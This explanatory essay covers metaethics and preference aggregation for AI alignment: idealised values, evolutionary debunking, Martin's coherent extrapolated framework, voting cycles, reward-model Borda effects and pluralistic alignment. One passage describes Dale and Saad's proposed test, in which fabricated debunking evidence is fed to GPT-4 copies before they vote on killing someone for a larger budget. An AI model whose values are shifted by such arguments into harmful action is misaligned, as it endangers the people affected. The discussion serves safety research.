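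Carlsmith still expects his possible idealised selves to agree on some things. They might want very different futures, but no plausible one would want to spend everything on eating bricks or torturing cats. This suggests a definition that fixes a few prohibitions and leaves more open elsewhere. Where the idealised selves disagree, Carlsmith thinks people have to create their values by choosing. If he is right, Martin was correct that delegation involves real decisions, but designers cannot make those decisions by finding out what is "actually" valuable.

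Even if everyone's values converged, people might all share the same mistake. Dale and Saad illustrate this with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but it is no longer justified. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, values are unjustified in the same way, because natural selection shaped them without tracking moral truth. Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial, but think that even unsound ones matter because they could change the values of an AI that found them convincing.

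The most ambitious of these arguments would undermine both ends of Martin's scale. A moral theory that people fixed in advance would lose its justification, and so would an instruction to follow the true theory, because evolution also shaped people's judgement that this is the right instruction.

For less ambitious arguments, Dale and Saad recommend an AI that changes its values too little over one that changes them too much, because a wrong change could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous AI safe. This is a reason for people to limit how much they defer even to an AI that reasons about ethics better than they do, provided they can correct its excessive caution later.

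Their own proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when its members largely agree. For example, they imagine three copies of GPT-4 playing a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The copies would receive fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to moral truth, and would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one copy voted no.

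This proposal would be the kind of partial deference Martin was looking for, because people would choose the members and the voting rule while the AIs did the moral reasoning. But three copies of one model may share mistakes that different instructions do not remove. The proposal also depends on inaction being safe, and Dale and Saad acknowledge that it is not safe in combat or on a motorway.

### Building on an uncertain theory

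In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (November 2025), Dai warned against building an AI that depends on one theory of what morality is. He recalled that as an intern at a software company, he quickly broke a random number generator that a colleague had designed for a product. Cryptographers learn from experiences like this not to trust their own untested inventions. Philosophers rarely get such a clear refutation, because they can simply accept their theories' absurd implications.

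Dai advises people to avoid staking anything highly consequential on new theories, though they can keep developing them. He argues that aligning an AI with human values is pointless if moral realism is true, because the AI should be finding and following the moral truth, but that building an AI to do that would be disastrous if realism is false. One commenter pointed out that the comparison with cryptography is imperfect, because cryptographers can fall back on well-tested algorithms and metaethics has no equivalent. Dai suggests that designers explain why their scheme would have a good or acceptable outcome under every plausible metaethical position.

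Martin's "Moral Realism" definition fails this test unless it has a fallback. Grace's summary of Bostrom includes one, in which the AI checks whether realism is true and does something else if it is not. But designers would then be trusting the AI's judgement on metaethics. CEV does somewhat better. Grace notes that if people care about objective morality, an AI following CEV would investigate it, and could still act on their other wishes if there is no such thing. But CEV would do badly if people's wishes depended heavily on how they reflected.

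Shah's world could be acceptable under more of these positions, but only if people remained able to change their minds. They could then act on any moral facts they discovered, and otherwise keep working out what they wanted. This advantage would disappear if the first people to reach a conclusion used their AIs to make it permanent.

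## What did Martin go on to propose?

Martin ended the 2019 essay by promising a way to make indirect methods more direct, then described one in a 2020 shortform post, "Improving preference learning approaches". This method, the coherent extrapolated framework (CEF), combines learned models of individual people with a vote among those models. Martin thought it was the closest approximation to a group's CEV that engineers could build with roughly the methods of the time.

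An AI first learns each person's preferences from what the person does and what the person approves of, and treats differences between the two as evidence of bias. Engineers then build a proxy agent for each person that acts on the learned preferences. Martin would allow amplification, so a proxy might reason better than the person it represents. Finally, the proxies vote on what to do, see the result, and vote again until the result is stable.

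Martin wanted researchers to work on combining people's preferences before an AI could reliably learn one person's, though many researchers thought this could wait. This was partly because the language model GPT-3 had led some people to expect advanced AI sooner. Even an AI that only ran a hospital would have to trade off many people's preferences, and a method that worked for one person might fail for a group.

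### Why behaviour is not enough

The first step faces an obstacle that Mindermann and Armstrong identified. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into conduct and so contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation, and must find a pair that satisfies:

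p(R) = π

Far too many pairs of planner and reward function R produce the person's policy π. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π, so even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. Whatever the AI then does, there is some R that fits the evidence and under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

Suppose Ada spends all her pay each month. She may want to save but lack the willpower. She may also be perfectly rational and want to spend it all, or want nothing and spend by reflex. Or she may hate spending and always choose what she likes least.

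Scientists often prefer the simplest of such explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that the last three explanations are among the simplest, because they need little beyond a description of Ada's behaviour. A sensible explanation must also specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It is a conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex. But even if it is false, reversing both the planner and the reward function gives an explanation about as simple as the original, with exactly the opposite preferences.

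### What approval adds

Martin's remedy assumes that people act and judge actions from the same preferences, but with some different biases. If Ada spends her pay but approves of a plan to save it, the mismatch suggests that bias affects her spending, her approval, or both. Martin notes that people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. Researchers already had separate methods for learning from behaviour and from approval, so Martin suggests first checking whether the two kinds of method produce agents that act differently.

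But giving or withholding approval is also behaviour. With a second planner for approval, the AI must now satisfy two equations:

p_act(R) = what Ada does

p_approve(R) = what Ada approves of

The evidence still fits an explanation in which both planners ignore R, or one in which R and both planners are reversed. Even if the AI excludes these absurd explanations, it cannot tell from the mismatch alone which source is biased. Ada may spend out of impatience, or she may praise saving because it sounds respectable. A bias that affects both sources equally produces no mismatch.

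Martin accepts that people would still have to label some examples of bias and hopes only that they would need to label fewer, though how many fewer is an empirical question. People's approval is also less stable than the method requires. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes, so an AI could mistake an effect of question order for a bias in Ada's conduct.

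### Three voters and a tie

Martin chose repeated voting because impossibility theorems limit what single-round voting rules can achieve. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, if three or more options can win, any rule that always picks one winner and has no dictator sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. Martin proposed letting the proxies vote strategically and seeing what outcome they settle on.

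An experiment with simple learning agents inspired Martin's proposal. The agents' behaviour seemed sensible to him, but the experiment was only a proof of concept. *Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (2023) describes research of this kind by Airiau and colleagues, in which all the agents can change their votes at the same time and each is rewarded according to how highly it ranked the winner.

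An example shows what repeated voting can and cannot do. Voter 1 ranks the options A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B. Under plurality voting, each person votes for one option, and the one with the most votes wins. If everyone votes sincerely, the three options tie, so the system needs a tie-breaking rule.

If ties go to A, voter 2 gets their last choice. By switching from B to C, voter 2 gives C two votes and gets their second choice. The result is then stable, since no voter can improve it alone. Other tie-breaking rules produce other winners:

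| Ties go to | Who switches | Votes of 1, 2 and 3 afterwards | Stable winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Voter 2, from B to C | A, C, C | C |
| B | Voter 3, from C to A | A, B, A | A |
| C | Voter 1, from A to B | B, B, C | B |

Repeated voting does settle on a winner, but an arbitrary rule picks it. The three voters and the three options are in exactly symmetrical positions, so any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must declare a tie. Repeated voting is misleading because its arbitrary result looks like a consensus.

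The result is also less stable than it seems. When C wins, voters 1 and 2 both prefer B and could get it by voting together. They might do so by accident, because voter 1 already has the worst outcome and loses nothing by trying B, after which voter 2 can return to B and make it win. Some of the learning agents in the experiment Martin cited occasionally vote at random to explore, which could start this process repeatedly.

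### Why CEF is more direct than CEV

Martin calls CEF more normatively direct than CEV because people choose in advance how to combine preferences. They decide that everyone's preferences count equally and that a particular voting procedure determines the result. CEV would leave these choices open, so Martin concedes that CEF might not produce humanity's CEV.

CEF is still less direct than a fixed moral theory. Designers would not have to choose between total and average utilitarianism in the earlier choice between two populations, because the proxies would vote. This puts CEF in the gap Martin had noticed in the middle of the scale. But designers would still have to decide who gets a proxy.

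The amount of extrapolation depends on the optional amplification. Without amplification, the proxies represent what people want now, with some biases removed. That falls well short of CEV, because Ada would learn nothing new about population ethics from having her impatience removed.

### Combining preferences in 2025 and 2026

Martin discussed a study of kidney exchanges that fitted a standard statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, to people's comparisons of pairs of patients. Martin thought this method too simple for the complex preferences an AI would learn. Developers nevertheless use the same model to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two answers, and developers fit one reward model to everyone's choices.

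Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what this does when annotators disagree. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. This voting rule gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks another answer below it. Suppose three annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and two prefer B to A. A wins by 3 points to 2. Now add C, a slightly worse paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce such near-copies. Because real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, they can also sometimes rank one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

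The survey also supports Martin's decision to model people separately. If each annotator makes only one comparison, developers cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split equally between two passionate camps. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to tell them apart. However, separate models do not fix a bad voting rule, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out about pluralistic methods in general.

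The closest current counterpart to CEF is the system in Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). It learns a few basic reward functions that many people share, and represents each person by a set of weights on them. A jury of these personal models then ranks several possible answers, and a voting rule picks one. Earlier research found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate someone's weights, so developers can add people with little data and update the jury as values change. Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Three quarters of the 16th-century group were traditionalists who gave equality a negative weight, while 70% of the 21st-century group were progressives who valued it highly. Changing the jury's members or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

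Freedman's jury votes only once, and the system treats people's mistakes as random noise, so it does not try to separate preference from bias as Martin proposed. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular option, because adding a near-copy of an option does not change the winner. But in the three-voter example, the winner depends on which option is eliminated first. B wins if A is eliminated, C wins if B is eliminated, and A wins if C is eliminated. Freedman's version follows every way of breaking the tie, so it would return all three as joint winners.

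Other researchers propose choosing by lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends setting the probabilities so that, on average, a majority would not prefer the result of any other lottery. For the three voters, each option gets a probability of one third. *Adaptive collective decision-making* (2024) describes a repeated process that can find these probabilities. A random voter draws two balls from an urn, each labelled with an option, and picks the option they prefer. The voter relabels the losing ball to match the winner and returns both to the urn. Occasionally, a random ball gets a random label. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandt (2021) ran the process on the same cycle of preferences, with 100 voters for each ranking, 5,000 balls and 500,000 rounds. He also proved that the share of rounds each option wins comes close to its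 recommended probability. Heymann (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, extends the process to AI systems that must take account of each user's context.

Like Martin's proxies, the urn's voters take many small steps, but the process never settles on one option, so it does not make a cycle look like agreement. Such a process suits a chatbot that answers similar questions millions of times, but it is harder to accept for a one-time decision about humanity's future.

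*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers a simpler lottery, random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and follows that voter's first choice. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, so the proxies would have no reason to vote strategically. But a compromise that everyone ranks second would never win.

Cycles may be common in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. The result presumably requires many options, which is the case when an AI can write any answer. With only three options and voters who rank them at random, the probability levels off at about 9%.

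### Are preferences the right target?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the whole approach. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and that these preferences change over time and between contexts. Satisfying a group's combined preferences may therefore not produce what is good for its members or what they would find acceptable. The paper recommends aligning each AI with norms suited to its social role, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on.

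This is a more serious problem for Martin's first step than for the vote. Martin's method assumes that one fixed set of preferences lies behind both what Ada does and what she approves of. If she forms her preferences as she goes, the mismatch may arise because she weighs her reasons differently in two situations. An AI that "corrected" it would then remove part of what she values.

In Martin's hospital, proxies for the staff and the other patients might outvote someone who needs an expensive treatment. Under a norm of medical care, that patient could have a claim to treatment regardless of the vote. But people would still need a way to agree on the norms. If A, B and C were three rules for allocating beds, the same cycle could arise. Requiring everyone's agreement would prevent a majority from imposing a rule, but it would let one person block all three. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the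 problem smaller, because a hospital's norms need the agreement of far fewer people than a goal for all of humanity.

### Martin's four positions on morality

Whether a vote is a sensible way to settle moral questions depends partly on whether those questions have right answers. Martin discussed this in a series of shortform posts, largely in reply to Lukas Gloor, who was writing essays defending moral anti-realism. Martin classified views by whether they accept two claims. The first, convergence, is that different ways of reasoning about ethics tend towards the same conclusions. The second, irreducible normativity, is that some facts about what people have reason to do or believe do not reduce to what anyone wants or endorses. The table lists the four positions Martin distinguished and what each would mean for CEF.

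| Position | Convergence | Irreducible normativity | Implication for CEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Accepts | Accepts | The vote is at best evidence of the moral truth, and every voter could be wrong |
| Prescriptivist anti-realism | Accepts | Rejects | Proxies that reason well should largely agree, so the voting rule matters little |
| Sceptical moral realism | Rejects | Accepts | Nobody can check the result against moral facts, which may not exist or may be unknowable |
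| Nihilist anti-realism | Rejects | Rejects | The vote is a compromise between people with different goals, and the rule may decide the outcome |

CEF is therefore most useful where its arbitrary features matter most. If everyone's proxy would reach the same answer, almost any voting rule would find it. But accepting convergence does not guarantee that the proxies would agree, because Martin means convergence between moral frameworks, not between people. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, argued that the principles with the best consequences are also those that everyone could will as universal laws and that nobody could reasonably reject. Even if he was right, proxies that represented people's present preferences could still form a voting cycle. To agree, they would need enough amplification to follow such arguments and be persuaded by them.

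Martin leans towards realism but is not certain of it. One of Martin's arguments is that if there are no facts about which beliefs are justified, then nothing justifies the belief that there are no such facts. Martin admits that this does not refute anti-realists, who do not use "justified" in that sense, but thinks it should sway someone undecided. The argument supports facts about belief rather than morality, so Martin relies on convergence to support moral facts.

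### Gloor's reply

Gloor argues that realists have not shown that their concept refers to anything definite. Almost everyone accepts their examples, such as having a reason to avoid agony, but these examples do not settle disputed cases. He compares this to seeing a few rocks among the clouds and concluding that they must belong to a mountain. Martin replies that people can see part of a slope and a peak. An ancient Egyptian surveyor who knew some working methods but no proofs could still reasonably suspect that mathematical facts lay behind them.

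In their later exchange, Gloor suggested that morality may be underdetermined, with right answers to some questions and none to others. He expects expert reasoners to agree that preference utilitarianism captures some important aspects of ethics, but not to agree on population ethics, even after ideal reflection. He would treat population ethics as part of each person's choice of life goals. Martin answered that disagreement in the newest and strangest part of ethics is what we would expect to see if ethics were halfway to convergence. Gloor pointed out that we would also expect it if there were no answer to find, so present disagreement doesn't show which view is right.

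They agree on more than this suggests. Martin thinks one of the correct moral rules may be a form of impartiality, similar to the rule in voting theory that it must not matter who casts which vote. Gloor would not call it a correct rule, but he thinks it stands out among the considerations people might use. CEF includes this rule by giving each person's preferences equal weight, so both of them support at least one of the things that designers would fix in advance.

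If Gloor is right about population ethics, a vote between a future with 10 billion people and one with 30 billion would not show which is better. He compares people who disagree about such questions to Democrats and Republicans, who can pursue different aims while respecting the same political process. CEF could provide such a process, but the losing side would need a reason to consider it fair, and a tie-breaking rule that happened to favour the other side would not give them one.
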